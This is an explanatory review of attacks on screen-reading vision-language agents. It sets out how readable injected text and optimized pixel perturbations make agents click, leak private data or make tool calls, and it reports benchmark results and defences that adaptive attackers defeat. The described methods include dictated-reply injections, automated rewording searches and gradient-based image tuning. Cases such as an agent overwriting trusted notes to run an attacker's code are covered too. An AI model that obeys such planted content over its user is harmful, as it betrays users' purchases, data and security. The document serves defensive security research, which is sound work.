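# Optimized Pixel Perturbations and Readable Injected Text as Threats to Vision-Language Agents

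## How a screen-reading agent can be attacked through what it sees

A vision-language agent is a program that uses an AI model to interpret images and text and choose actions, such as clicking, typing and calling other software. People use these agents to shop, book rooms and fill in forms. The agent works from pictures of the screen, and strangers supply much of what a screen shows. An attacker can use a readable injection, which consists of legible words or interface elements placed on screen to make the agent act for the attacker. An attacker can also use an optimized perturbation, a change to an image's pixels that a computer calculates to alter the model's behaviour. People usually cannot notice or understand such a change.

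Suppose a shopper asks an agent to buy a desk lamp for under forty dollars. The agent searches an online marketplace and gets a grid of twelve lamps. Eleven are from honest sellers, and the other is a sixty-dollar lamp listed by an attacker who wants the agent to buy it despite the price limit.

### From screenshot to click

The agent works in a loop that starts when the application that calls the model captures the screen. Often the application also has to shrink the screenshot. According to *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's current guide to letting its Claude models use a mouse and keyboard, developers must resize large screenshots themselves because the service rejects any that exceed its limits.

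The model's vision encoder then turns the picture into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The common design cuts the image into small patches of fixed size and computes vectors from them. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) traces the history of this design. The language part of the model receives the vectors together with the shopper's request and writes a reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

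A computer-use agent sees screenshots and acts by mouse and keyboard, so its reply has to give a position on the screen. A browser agent also gets a labelled list of the page's elements and picks from it. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in which the model recommends clicking element 21 and adds that this element matches the product the user wants. Ordinary code then searches the reply for the command, keeps "click 21" and discards the explanation. In the replies Han and colleagues analysed, at most about one token in eight affected the click.

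The newest commercial interfaces rely less on the parser. Claude returns a click as a structured record with coordinates. OpenAI's current guide offers a similar tool, though it recommends that GPT-6 Astra write short scripts for the application to run. Either way, the application carries out the action, the page changes, and the loop starts again with a new screenshot. Claude can also return several actions at once, so a single misleading screenshot may lead to a click, some typing and another click before the model receives a new one.

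A shopping agent's model converts both the shopper's request and the seller's photo into vectors, and the pixels carry no record of who put them there. Anthropic warns that instructions on webpages or inside images may override the user's own, and OpenAI writes in its guide, "Page content can influence the model."

### Who can put things on the screen

Most attackers control very little of a page. Han and colleagues study an attacker who supplies a single product image or profile photo and cannot change the website's code, the agent's software or the user's request. A lamp seller on a marketplace is in this position, and also cannot choose which listings appear nearby. The marketplace may rank its lamps differently for each search, so the seller's listing might appear third today and ninth tomorrow, and its label changes with its position. An image that reliably makes the model write "click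 3" would then make the agent click another seller's lamp.

Attackers differ in how much of an agent's screen they control. An advertiser has a slot of fixed size, such as a pop-up, and a reviewer or commenter has a text box. According to *Render Before Reading* (2026), any email sender, web-page author or collaborator on a shared document can plant an instruction that an agent later reads. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) add a stranger who posts an image in a public channel that an agent monitors on the chat service Discord. A website's owner controls everything a visiting agent sees there, and some published attacks assume this level of control. WebInject, for example, alters pixels across the entire rendered page, so Han and colleagues leave it out of their comparison. Such results apply to malicious websites but are weak evidence of what a seller could do with one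 thumbnail on an honest site.

### Two uses of one photograph

The seller's simplest move is to print a command in the product photo to choose this lamp. The encoder turns the lettering into vectors along with the rest of the picture, and the language part may then treat the words as an instruction. This takes no calculation or knowledge of the model, but it does not always work. Chen and colleagues observe that a model that can read text in an image will not necessarily let it override an explicit request. They suggest one possible reason is that models get less training in following instructions through images than through text.

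The seller can instead tune the photo's pixels without visibly changing it. The seller first chooses the reply they want from the model, such as the command that clicks the sixty-dollar lamp. A model assigns every possible reply a probability. For each pixel, the seller computes whether making it slightly brighter or darker raises the probability of the chosen reply, adjusts all the pixels accordingly, and repeats. Because the grid of listings keeps changing, Han and colleagues run this procedure over many simulated pages, varying the listing's position and neighbours. On each page, they set the target to the label the seller's listing has there.

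The perturbation budget, written epsilon or ε, is the most that any pixel value may change, and it keeps the photo looking normal. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, then |x′ − x| ≤ ε at every pixel. Each colour of each pixel is a number from 0 to 255, so researchers write the budget as a fraction of 255. With a budget of 8/255, a value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. Han and colleagues allow 16/255.

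*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a well-known explanation of why such small changes can affect a network. A single unit in a network multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker changes each of n inputs by ε in the direction that increases the sum, and the weights have average magnitude m, the sum grows by ε × m × n. A colour thumbnail of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 values, so with ε at 8/255 and every weight of magnitude 0.01, the sum rises by about 38. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and would typically change the sum by only about 0.1. An optimizer can therefore find a pattern whose effects all add up in one direction, even when the network tolerates random noise of the same strength.

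### What the attacker knows

To work out which way to move each pixel, an attacker needs gradients, the numbers that describe how the output responds to each part of the input. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients from them, which is possible with open-weight models because anyone can download them. Closed models run on their owner's service, where the attacker is usually black-box, able only to send inputs and look at outputs. The lamp seller can still subscribe to a commercial agent, point it at a copy of the marketplace page and watch what it does. Revising an attack based on how the target or its defence responds is called an adaptive attack. The seller cannot see the real shopper's request, so Chen and colleagues test attacks both with and without knowledge of it.

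An attacker without access to a closed model's gradients can use those of an open model, the surrogate, to build an image and hope that it also works on the closed one. If it does, the attack transfers. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) gives the usual definition of transfer, in which images crafted for one model mislead others with different architectures and training data. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) ranks transfer as easiest between copies of one architecture trained on different data, harder between architectures that do the same task, and hardest between networks for different tasks.

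Transferring an attack to a second model may be even harder when the target is an agent. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that this is because an agent has far more possible outputs than a classifier. A classifier with a thousand labels has a thousand possible outputs, while a model with a vocabulary of N tokens has N^L possible replies of length L. With 100,000 tokens and a twenty-token command, there are 10^100 possible replies. Making a second model produce one exact reply out of that many is much harder than making it choose any wrong label.

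### What counts as success

Studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Each study uses its own definition of that goal, and the definitions matter more than one might expect.

In a hypothetical example, the lamp seller makes 100 attempts. In 80 of them, the model's reply names the sixty-dollar lamp as the best choice. Only 60 of those replies contain a command that the parser accepts; the rest praise the lamp without giving a command or get the format wrong. In 45 of the 60, the label in the command belongs to the seller's listing, and the browser opens it. Five of those runs then stall at a login page, so 40 purchases go through. A paper could accurately report a success rate of 80, 60, 45 or 40 percent, depending on which outcome it counts as success.

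The middle steps are stricter when the attack depends on a tool call. Chen and colleagues stress that the model must issue a real call, not merely describe one, with the exact function name and the right arguments. One spelling mistake can stop the call from running, and the attack then fails.

Han and colleagues measure attack success at two of the later points. They ran SeeAct, a browser agent, on five open-weight models (LLaVA-1.5-13B, LLaVA-1.6-34B, MiniCPM-o-8B, Phi-3-Vision-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B), and their attack led to the wrong click in 90.0% of attempts and a completed purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9%. They included only tasks that the agent completed without interference and in which it chose a listing other than the attacker's, so each success is a changed decision. Without this filter, the success rate would include sales that would have happened anyway.

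Sometimes the harm comes well after the agent's action. Chen and colleagues ran the Discord case on OpenClaw, an agent that used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The posted image led the agent to overwrite a file of notes that it treats as trusted. When a later message arrived, the altered notes let the attacker's code run without the usual security prompts. Anyone counting tool calls would have marked the attack complete when the agent overwrote the file, before the attacker's code ran.

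### Where the two attacks come from

Optimized perturbations began with image classifiers, programs that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change r to an image x that would make a classifier f output a label l of the attacker's choosing, so that f(x + r) = l, while keeping every pixel in its legal range. The altered images looked like the originals, yet AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, classified a whole set of them as ostriches. Szegedy and colleagues named such images adversarial examples. Many of them also fooled other networks, even ones trained on entirely separate data, and this finding began the study of how attacks transfer between models. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the slow search with a single step along the sign of the gradient.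 Their altered picture of a panda, which a classifier labelled a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, is probably the best-known image in the field. Later vision-language models have the same weakness. Bailey and colleagues coined the term "image hijacks" for images optimized to steer such a model while it runs, as Jica, Satvaty and colleagues (2026) recount in *Walking the Embedding Space*.

Readable injections trace back to CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that it was learning to read. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) then found, in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, that written words could override everything else in a picture. CLIP identified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod, and mistook a dog for a pizza when the picture included the word "pizza", The Decoder reported. OpenAI called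 these typographic attacks and pointed out that they need only pen and paper. The words just made CLIP mislabel a picture, but Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that words could also give a model instructions. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that a chatbot's attacker would be the person typing to it. Greshake and colleagues planted instructions in content that the model would fetch by itself, such as web pages, social media posts and emails, and called this indirect prompt injection. Microsoft's Bing Chat, reading a page from the browser's sidebar, followed text on it that human visitors could not see. The researchers also built an example with the instructions inside an image.

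Both attacks differ from a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker and might upload a picture to get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse. The harmful request is the user's own, so the picture doesn't have to override an honest one. Here, the shopper wants a cheap lamp, and the seller's photo has to override that request. The same image can sometimes work for both kinds of attack. Jica and colleagues study an attacker who submits images with embedded instructions to a service that answers from a private collection. They note that such an image would still work if an innocent user submitted it, but the attacker would no longer see the replies and could not adapt.

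### Which attack to worry about

Researchers and developers can take three views on where to spend their effort. One is that readable text is the main threat, because anyone can write it without access to the model, and it already influences agents that people use. Another is that optimized pixels are the threat to plan for, because a person checking the page sees nothing wrong, and a model that has learned to distrust planted instructions may still be unprotected against altered pixels. The third is that both are one problem, because in either case the model follows a stranger's content instead of its user's wishes, and a defence against only one attack leaves the agent exposed to the other.

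## The case that readable text is the main threat

The first argument is that readable text attacks are easier to carry out. An attacker needs only an image editor to add a sentence to a product photo, while optimizing pixels usually requires gradients, which the owners of closed models don't share. If the sentence fails, the attacker can reword it and try again on their own subscription to the same agent, using each reply to judge how close the attempt came.

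*AgentTypo* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that plants readable text in images. The attacker can change only the photos and descriptions in their own listing. Software tried the text in different places, sizes and colours, favouring versions that several stand-in captioning models could read back and penalizing changes that a viewer would notice. A language model then reworded the text based on earlier attempts. On 77 tasks set on a classified-ads site, a shop and a forum, the altered images alone misled a GPT-4o agent 45% of the time, against 23% for an earlier attack that tuned pixels on a surrogate model. When the attacker could also plant text in the page, the rate reached 68%. The paper adds that printed text can give the agent an exact false email address to pass on, which the pixel attack never managed to do.

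### Plain instructions against earlier agents

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents carry out such attacks to completion. Its 306 test pages imitate Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client. Each page shows a legible instruction, in a pop-up on the shopping, travel and news pages and as an ordinary message on the Messenger and email pages. A typical instruction tells the agent to find a file of bank details on the user's computer and fill in a form with them. The attacker knows neither the user's request nor the model behind the agent. Cao and colleagues counted an attempt when the agent started the planted task and a success when it finished. Three language models voted on each run, and their votes matched human labels for 98% of attempts and 95% of successes.

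Cao and colleagues ran browser agents on GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. All six attempted the planted task on at least 94.7% of the pages with pop-ups. They finished it less often, at rates from 49.1% for GPT-4o on the news pages to 100% for Sonnet 3.7 on Amazon. Cao and colleagues also ran two Claude models as computer-use agents in Anthropic's own framework, which adds protections against injection. Sonnet 3.7 finished the planted task on 31.7% of Amazon pages and 46.2% of Messenger pages. Sonnet 3.5 finished it on 51.3% of Messenger pages, but on only 4.4% of Amazon pages and none of the BBC pages. Cao and colleagues credit Anthropic's protections for the lower rates, but the computer-use agents faced a different set of test cases, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

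A warning in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, helped in some combinations of site and model and hurt in others. How closely the planted task matched the user's task mattered more. On the email pages, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the planted task 96.67% of the time when the user had asked it to reply to messages, and 16.67% when the user had asked for a summary. This helps the lamp seller, because a planted request to buy a lamp closely resembles the task that brought the agent to the page.

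*MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker with even less room than a pop-up or an email can offer, one who can only post user content in a phone app, such as a review or comment. Its 1,111 test images, made from 96 screenshots of ten apps, each contain planted text in the app's own style that steers the agent toward a particular wrong action. The agent took that action in 30.2% of tests with GPT-4o-mini, 28.9% with Qwen3-VL-8B, 28.6% with GLM-4.5V, 25.0% with Qwen3-VL-30B and 23.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Success rates varied more by app and by action than by model. They averaged 43% on Amazon, where reviews fill much of the screen, and 20% on TikTok. Text meant to make the agent wait or swipe worked up to 88% of the time, while text meant to redirect it to a different button or get it to enable a permission worked 17 to 26% of the time.

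Guo and colleagues had a language model rate how genuine 200 of these screens looked, and the ratings had no relation to attack success (a correlation of −0.03). Filtering out odd-looking content would therefore be no more likely to catch the effective samples than the others. A small model asked to spot the altered screens caught 58.7% of them and wrongly flagged 36.5% of the clean ones. The attack success rates need some discounting, because they tested one screenshot at a time and did not measure how often the models chose wrongly on clean screens.

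### Models that read images without obeying them

Most of these models are old, and newer ones resist this kind of text much better. Chen and colleagues wrote instructions in the VPI-Bench style into document images and tested them on closed models from 2026. When the text asked for a specific tool call, Claude Opus 4.7 never made it, GPT-5.5 made it 9% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro made it 18% of the time. When the text asked for private data, none of the three revealed it. The models can read the injected instructions but usually don't follow them. If they resist reliably, defenders need to add much less protection of their own, which is the main objection to treating readable text as the bigger threat.

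Two research groups compared the effect of the same injection presented as ordinary text and as a picture of text. In *Render Before Reading*, researchers at ETH Zurich and Leiden University first gave six models two incompatible harmless instructions, one typed and one inside an image. The models almost always followed either instruction when it appeared alone. When given both, they followed the typed one more often, by a factor of 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 300 for Kimi-K2.6.

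The researchers turned this gap into a defence, Pictionary, in which the application converts all untrusted text into images before the model sees it. They tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, office, travel and Slack tasks in which the attacker's instruction arrives in a tool's output. They first used seven fixed injections. For a much stronger attack, two automated systems searched for better wordings, and seven experts spent 144 hours writing their own, at a cost of about $20,000. The researchers then replayed every wording against six models on the banking tasks and counted a task as compromised if any wording worked.

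| Model | Fixed injections, text → image | Pooled adaptive attacks, text → image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 14.3% → 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% → 0.8% | 97.6% → 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% → 0.0% | 19.0% → 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% → 7.7% | 83.3% → 31.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.6% → 0.0% | not tested |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% → 12.3% | 77.8% → 40.0% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 60.8% → 22.3% | not tested |
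| Grok 4.3 | 32.3% → 23.8% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.1% → 41.5% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% → 49.2% | 100.0% → 97.8% |

Rendering looked like a strong defence against fixed injections almost everywhere. Under the pooled attacks, it kept nearly all of its benefit for Haiku 4.5 and almost none for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were hard to attack with or without rendering, so it could add little protection.

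In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated injected commands by type. They planted commands in 191 documents while the user asked an ordinary question about each document. A command might tell the model to add a marker after its answer, put the answer in a special format, or replace it with a fixed phrase.

| Model | Add a marker, text → image | Reformat, text → image | Replace the answer, text → image |
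|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% → 5.0% | 71.7% → 11.4% | 98.7% → 78.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% → 0.0% | 72.1% → 0.0% | 29.5% → 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% → 0.0% | 5.1% → 0.0% | 0.9% → 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% → 47.3% | 97.9% → 59.8% | 30.6% → 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1% → 4.5% | 61.6% → 1.9% | 0.2% → 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9% → 0.6% | 89.3% → 6.7% | 3.6% → 0.0% |

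Qwen3-VL-8B ignored most image commands to add a marker but replaced its whole answer on 78% of pages, a difference that a single average would hide. Gemini could transcribe and correctly identify more than 90% of the image commands to add a marker or reformat but carried out far fewer, so misreading the text doesn't explain the failures either. When Liu and colleagues ran the page images through text-recognition software and gave Qwen the transcripts, errors included, it obeyed 41.8% of the commands, compared with 1.1% when it was given the images themselves.

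Models follow an injected command less often when it is rendered as an image, but an attacker who tries several wordings can recover some of the lost success. Liu and colleagues put the command on a page of its own, ranked sixteen wordings on 30 documents, and tried the best eight on 60 others. For Qwen, the gap between text and image success rates on adding a marker fell from 37 percentage points with one try to 3 with eight, and reformatting reached 100% in both forms. Gemini followed the same pattern for those two commands but still refused to replace its answer. GPT-5-nano kept a significant gap for every command, however many wordings they tried. Eight tries is very few, so the Qwen and Gemini results are strong evidence against relying on models to resist rendered commands. The GPT-5-nano result, like the one for Haiku 4.5, is evidence that some models still resist them after repeated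 attempts.

The habit seems to come from training. *Render Before Reading* compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions later trained to follow instructions. For Qwen3.5-9B, the later training raised the success of typed injections from 2.4% to 69.0%, but that of image injections only from 0.0% to 4.8%. The researchers then trained three small models on harmless instructions inside images, and the success of image injections rose by 13 to 19 points. They expect a similar effect from training models to operate a screen, which developers of computer-use agents do. Pictionary also has nothing to convert when the untrusted content is already a screenshot, and the researchers state that it gives no protection there.

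### Dictating the reply

Chen and colleagues got around the habit on some of the strongest closed models of early 2026. Each of their 100 test tasks pairs a document image with a genuine question about it, so the injection has to work despite a real request. The attacker controls only the image and adds one line of text at the top.

The attacker has two goals, to leak private data and to trigger a tool call. For the data leak, the system prompt contains an invented user's private details and tells the model not to disclose them. The attack succeeds if the reply contains the particular detail the attacker wants, such as a health condition. For the tool call, the model has a tool that it may use only if the user's request explicitly requires it. The attack succeeds only if the model makes the exact call the attacker chose.

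An ordinary injection describes a task, which the model must treat as an order and put ahead of the user's request. Chen and colleagues' attack, Repeat-After-Me, instead shows the model the opening of the reply the attacker wants and asks it to begin with those words. If the attacker wants a tool call, the opening contains the call itself. To extract a secret the attacker doesn't know, the opening supplies the first few words of a sentence that would reveal it, and the model often completes the sentence. The model can still answer the user's question afterwards, so it never has to choose between the two requests.

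If the line fails, Claude Opus 4.6 writes 32 rewordings, a program prints each one on the image and sends it to the target, and Opus 4.6 scores the responses from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring rewording becomes the starting point for the next round. The search stops at the first success or after 50 rounds (1,600 queries). Chen and colleagues also kept a library of wordings that had worked before, to give each new search a better start. A fixed rule, not the scoring model, decides the final result.

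In the table below, the first four columns of figures show the success rate for exact tool calls as Chen and colleagues added each part of the attack. The last column shows the data leak rate for the full attack.

| Model | Plain instruction | Dictated reply | With library | With search | Data leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 4% | 6% | 47% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 6% | 6% | 47% | 99% |
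| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 32% | 75% | 85% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24% | 78% | 85% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% | 41% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1% | 29% | 51% | 85% | 82% |

On the open-weight models, dictating the reply adds 28 to 54 percentage points by itself, and the library and the search add the rest. On Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, it adds almost nothing by itself, and nearly all of the 47% comes from the search. Someone who tested either model with a few clever injections would have concluded that it was safe. The successful searches took a median of 17 rounds on Opus 4.7 and 12 on GPT-5.5 (roughly 540 and 380 queries), but only one round on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pixel attacks built on open models reached at most 10% on the same goals and targets.

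The attacker may not be able to query the shopper's model hundreds of times, or may not know which model it is. To test this case, Chen and colleagues sent the tool-call images they had tuned on Opus 4.7 unchanged to the other two closed models. The images worked 20% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a little under half the rate of images tuned directly on each model. The success rate fell less when the attacker did not know the user's request. A tuned line printed on a different document with a different question still worked 30% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

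They also tested the idea in a simulated version of OpenClaw, the agent from the Discord case, which wraps messages from strangers in warnings. Even after a long search, typed injections succeeded in only 32% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro and never on GPT-5.5. A basic typed message combined with a tuned image succeeded in 100% and 90% of cases, respectively. The image made the attack more effective, although the rendering studies suggest that instructions work less well in images than in typed text. The typed message still helped, since it tried to pass off what followed as coming from the bot's owner.

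The injected line has to be conspicuous to work well on Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Moving it from the top of the image to the middle cut success on tool calls from 47% to 18% on Opus 4.7 and to 0% on GPT-5.5. Shrinking the letters to 8 pixels cut it to 7% and 5%, respectively, and when the strip behind the words nearly matched the page, both fell to 0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less sensitive to these changes. It still followed 63% of lines in the middle, 76% in 8-pixel type and 77% at the lowest contrast. A person who glanced at the image would probably see an attack that works on the two more resistant models, but people use agents largely so that they don't have to look.

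The study's 1,600 queries cost money, though far less than the human experts in *Render Before Reading*. A more important limit for agents that read screens is that Chen and colleagues placed the image in the user's turn of the conversation. Some services let an application return an image as a tool result instead, which is a natural place for a screenshot, and models are trained to give tool results less authority than the user. Chen and colleagues did not test this arrangement and expect their attack to be weaker there. The pooled attacks on AgentDojo, which arrived in tool results, reached success rates of only 11.9% on Opus 4.7 and 16.7% on GPT-5.5 when rendered as images. The two groups used different tasks and searches, so the position of the image may explain only part of the difference. Still, 47% is probably too high an estimate for an agent whose screenshots arrive as tool results.

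### Partial defences

Chen and colleagues tried seven simple defences against images they had tuned on the undefended models. Some add a warning to the system prompt, some blur the image slightly, and some use OCR (software that extracts text from images) to give the model a separate transcript. The table shows how often the tool-call attack still worked.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
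|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Prompt: treat images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Prompt: call tools only for the user | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Shrink the image and enlarge it again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Transcript with injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, plus a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Full transcript between two warnings | 21% | 6% | 5% |

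For each model, at least one defence brings the rate to 5% or lower, but no defence does so for all three. Blurring works best on GPT-5.5, which also had trouble with small type, and does little to protect Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table overstates how well all of the defences work, because the attacker didn't know about them. An attacker who reran the search with the defence in place would presumably succeed more often, but Chen and colleagues did not measure by how much.

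### Pop-ups that look ordinary

Injected text that spells out a tool call looks strange to a reader, and a detector can be trained to spot it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies planted text that looks like ordinary website content. Its benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, puts a pop-up over copies of ten real sites, including Walmart, Airbnb and the BBC. The pop-up asks visitors to confirm that they are human, sign in, allow notifications or install a price-comparison extension. Its button leads to the attacker's page or starts a download. The address appears only in the page's code, so the screenshot contains nothing suspicious for a detector to find.

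Zhang and colleagues record how far each attack gets. In diversion, the agent reaches the attacker's page. In engagement, it clicks, types or otherwise interacts there. In compromise, it does what the attacker wanted, by typing into a sign-in form, granting a permission or requesting a file. These levels help show what a defence contributes, because some attacks stop partway even without one. With no defence, 15.3% of the browser agent's runs on pages with a sign-in or permission form reached the attacker's page and stopped there.

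The agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model. Without defences, the attacker compromised the computer-use agent in 92.0% of runs and the browser agent in 89.3%. Zhang and colleagues then tested ten defences for the computer-use agent and eleven for the browser agent, one at a time, and let the attacker adapt to each. The attacker received a description of the defence and feedback from it, and had up to ten tries to reword the pop-up and adjust the page's appearance. With the defences, the attacker compromised the computer-use agent in 91.87% of runs on average and the browser agent in 91.99%.

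Those averages mostly reflect defences that did nothing even before the attacker adapted. A comparison with VPI-Bench's pop-ups, which state the malicious task openly, is more informative. On those pop-ups, four of the same defences cut compromise of the browser agent from 35.1% to zero: two versions of WARD, a model that classifies pages as malicious or harmless; SnapGuard, which analyses the screenshot; and DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task. On AdaptiveVPI's pages, before any adaptation, the browser agent's compromise rate was 88.7% and 87.0% with the two versions of WARD, and 70.4% with DeAction. SnapGuard held it to 15.9%, largely because plain borders in the browser agent's screenshots happened to trigger its check on visual complexity. Once the attacker adapted, the rate under SnapGuard rose to 80.6%.

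One response is to train the detector on the new pages, as Zhang and colleagues did with the larger version of WARD. The compromise rate fell to zero for both agents, but false alarms on harmless versions of the same pop-ups rose from 1.1% for each agent to 38.9% for the computer-use agent and 76.7% for the browser agent. Real sites also ask people to sign in again or allow notifications, so an agent that stops at most such requests isn't much use for shopping.

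The successful pages kept working when Zhang and colleagues switched the agents to other open-weight models. With Gemma-4-12B, average compromise was 92.2% for the computer-use agent and 84.1% for the browser agent. With Muse-Glimmer-30B, it was 83.9% and 94.7%, respectively. These figures cover only pages that had already worked on Qwen3-VL-8B, so they are somewhat higher than a fresh sample would give. All three models are small, and they did not test the pop-ups on a closed model.

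## The case that optimized pixels are the threat to plan for

A readable injection has to appear on the screen, where a moderator or a detector can also find it. The marketplace can scan product photos for text and take down the lamp seller's listing. Developers can train models to ignore planted instructions, and the strongest closed models already ignore most of the plain ones. People who consider optimized perturbations the greater threat reply that these defenses all depend on an instruction being present. A tuned photo shows the real lamp and contains no words, and an agent that falls for it still buys a lamp, as the shopper asked. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, argue that guard models would let such a purchase through for that reason.

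The view also rests on how well the attack works. A seller who has the model's weights can run a copy of the agent, test versions of the photo on it, and upload only one that works. In several experiments on open-weight models, photos tuned this way determined the agent's choice more than 90% of the time, while plain printed commands succeeded much less often on the same models.

### Minimizing a loss over many pages

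To tune a photo, the seller needs a number that measures how far the model is from giving the wanted reply. Researchers mostly use the average negative log-probability of the reply's tokens. If the reply has M tokens, y₁ to y_M, and P is the probability that the model gives each token after the ones before it, the loss on one page is

L = −(1/M) × [log P(y₁) + log P(y₂) + … + log P(y_M)]

A token with a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the total before averaging, and a token with a probability of 90% adds about 0.1. So a loss near zero means the model is almost certain to write the whole reply.

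Because the seller's listing can appear anywhere in the grid, Han and colleagues average this loss over many simulated pages, matching the wanted reply to the listing's label on each. They look for the pixel change δ that solves this problem:

minimize the average of L over positions k and neighbouring listings z, with |δ| ≤ ε at every pixel

Nobody can compute this average exactly over twelve positions and thousands of other lamps, so at each step the optimizer picks a position and some neighbours at random, computes the gradient on that page, and changes the pixels slightly. It then brings any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back within that limit. Agents also resize screenshots and cut them into patches with ordinary image software, which gradients can't pass through, so Han and colleagues rewrote those steps so that gradients can.

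The parser ignores most of the reply, so an optimizer that targets all of it wastes much of its small budget. Han and colleagues traced the agent's code to find which tokens reach the browser and computed the loss on those alone. This cut the average target from 88 tokens to 9.5 and raised success from 70.4% to 91.9%. An attacker who knew the model but not the agent's code would probably have a success rate closer to 70.4%.

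### What a small budget can do

An invented example shows why the size of the picture matters. Suppose an agent chooses between two lamps by a single score, a weighted sum of all the pixel values it receives, and the honest seller's lamp is ahead by 2. To change the choice, the attacker has to shift the score by more than this lead, which is called the decision margin. Let pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the weights on the attacker's pixels have an average size of 0.0005, twenty times smaller than in the earlier thumbnail example. The largest possible shift is then ε × 0.0005 × n, where n is the number of pixel values the attacker controls.

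With a budget of 8/255 and a million pixel values, the shift can reach 15.7, nearly eight times the margin. A colour thumbnail of 200 by 200 pixels has only 120,000 values and can shift the score by at most 1.88, so the agent still picks the honest lamp. If the seller doubles the budget to 16/255, the thumbnail's maximum shift rises to 3.76, which is enough to change the agent's choice.

Real networks aren't linear, but WebMirage, an attack by Han and colleagues, shows both patterns. On retail pages, its average success rate across five models was 73.2% at a budget of 8/255, 93.8% at 16/255 and 98.9% at 32/255. On test pages with four listings of equal size, it succeeded 62.8% of the time when the attacker's image filled 2% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5% and 97.4% at 10%. A 200 by 200 thumbnail fills about 4% of a 1280 by 720 screenshot. The linear example predicts a jump from certain failure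 to certain success at one threshold, but the measured rates rise gradually, presumably because the margin differs from task to task.

### Instructions, strings and perceptions

Researchers tune images toward three different aims, and the choice affects how well an image holds up when the page or the question changes.

An image can act as an instruction. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) describes perturbations that work as soft prompts, which affect the model as a typed instruction would but don't correspond to any words. The model still gives relevant answers to whatever a user asks about the image, but those answers lean toward a sentiment, political slant or advertisement that the attacker chose. On models such as LLaVA, these images could have a stronger effect than an explicit instruction in plain text. In the lamp seller's case, this would be a photo that makes the agent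 answer as if its developer had told it to recommend this seller.

An image can also make a model output a particular string, such as "click 3". WebMirage and most other attacks on agents do this. Strings are an easy target. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) note in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* that the original image hijacks made LLaVA print a fixed string 94% of the time at a budget of only 4/255. The same budget was not enough to make the model assert a false fact consistently, because an image tuned for one question often stops working when the question changes.

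Changing what the model perceives avoids that problem. The seller's photo of a plain lamp would then look to the model like the brass lamp the shopper described, whatever anyone asked about it. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar tried to make a photo of one thing, such as a dog, look to Qwen3-VL like another, such as a cat. They tuned the dog photo until each vector that the language part of the model receives from it matched the vector from the same place in the cat photo. The tuning didn't use the text of the model's reply. They counted a success only if the model named the cat as the main object, confirmed that a cat was present and denied that there was a dog. This happened in 8.7% of 469 image pairs at 2/255, 38.2% at 4/255 and 72% at 16/255. When they tuned the image toward a written description of the cat instead, success stayed at about 24% from 4/255 upward. Even a successful replacement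 could keep traces of the original. The model described one altered photo as a tabby cat lying on the sunlit stone steps where the dog had been.

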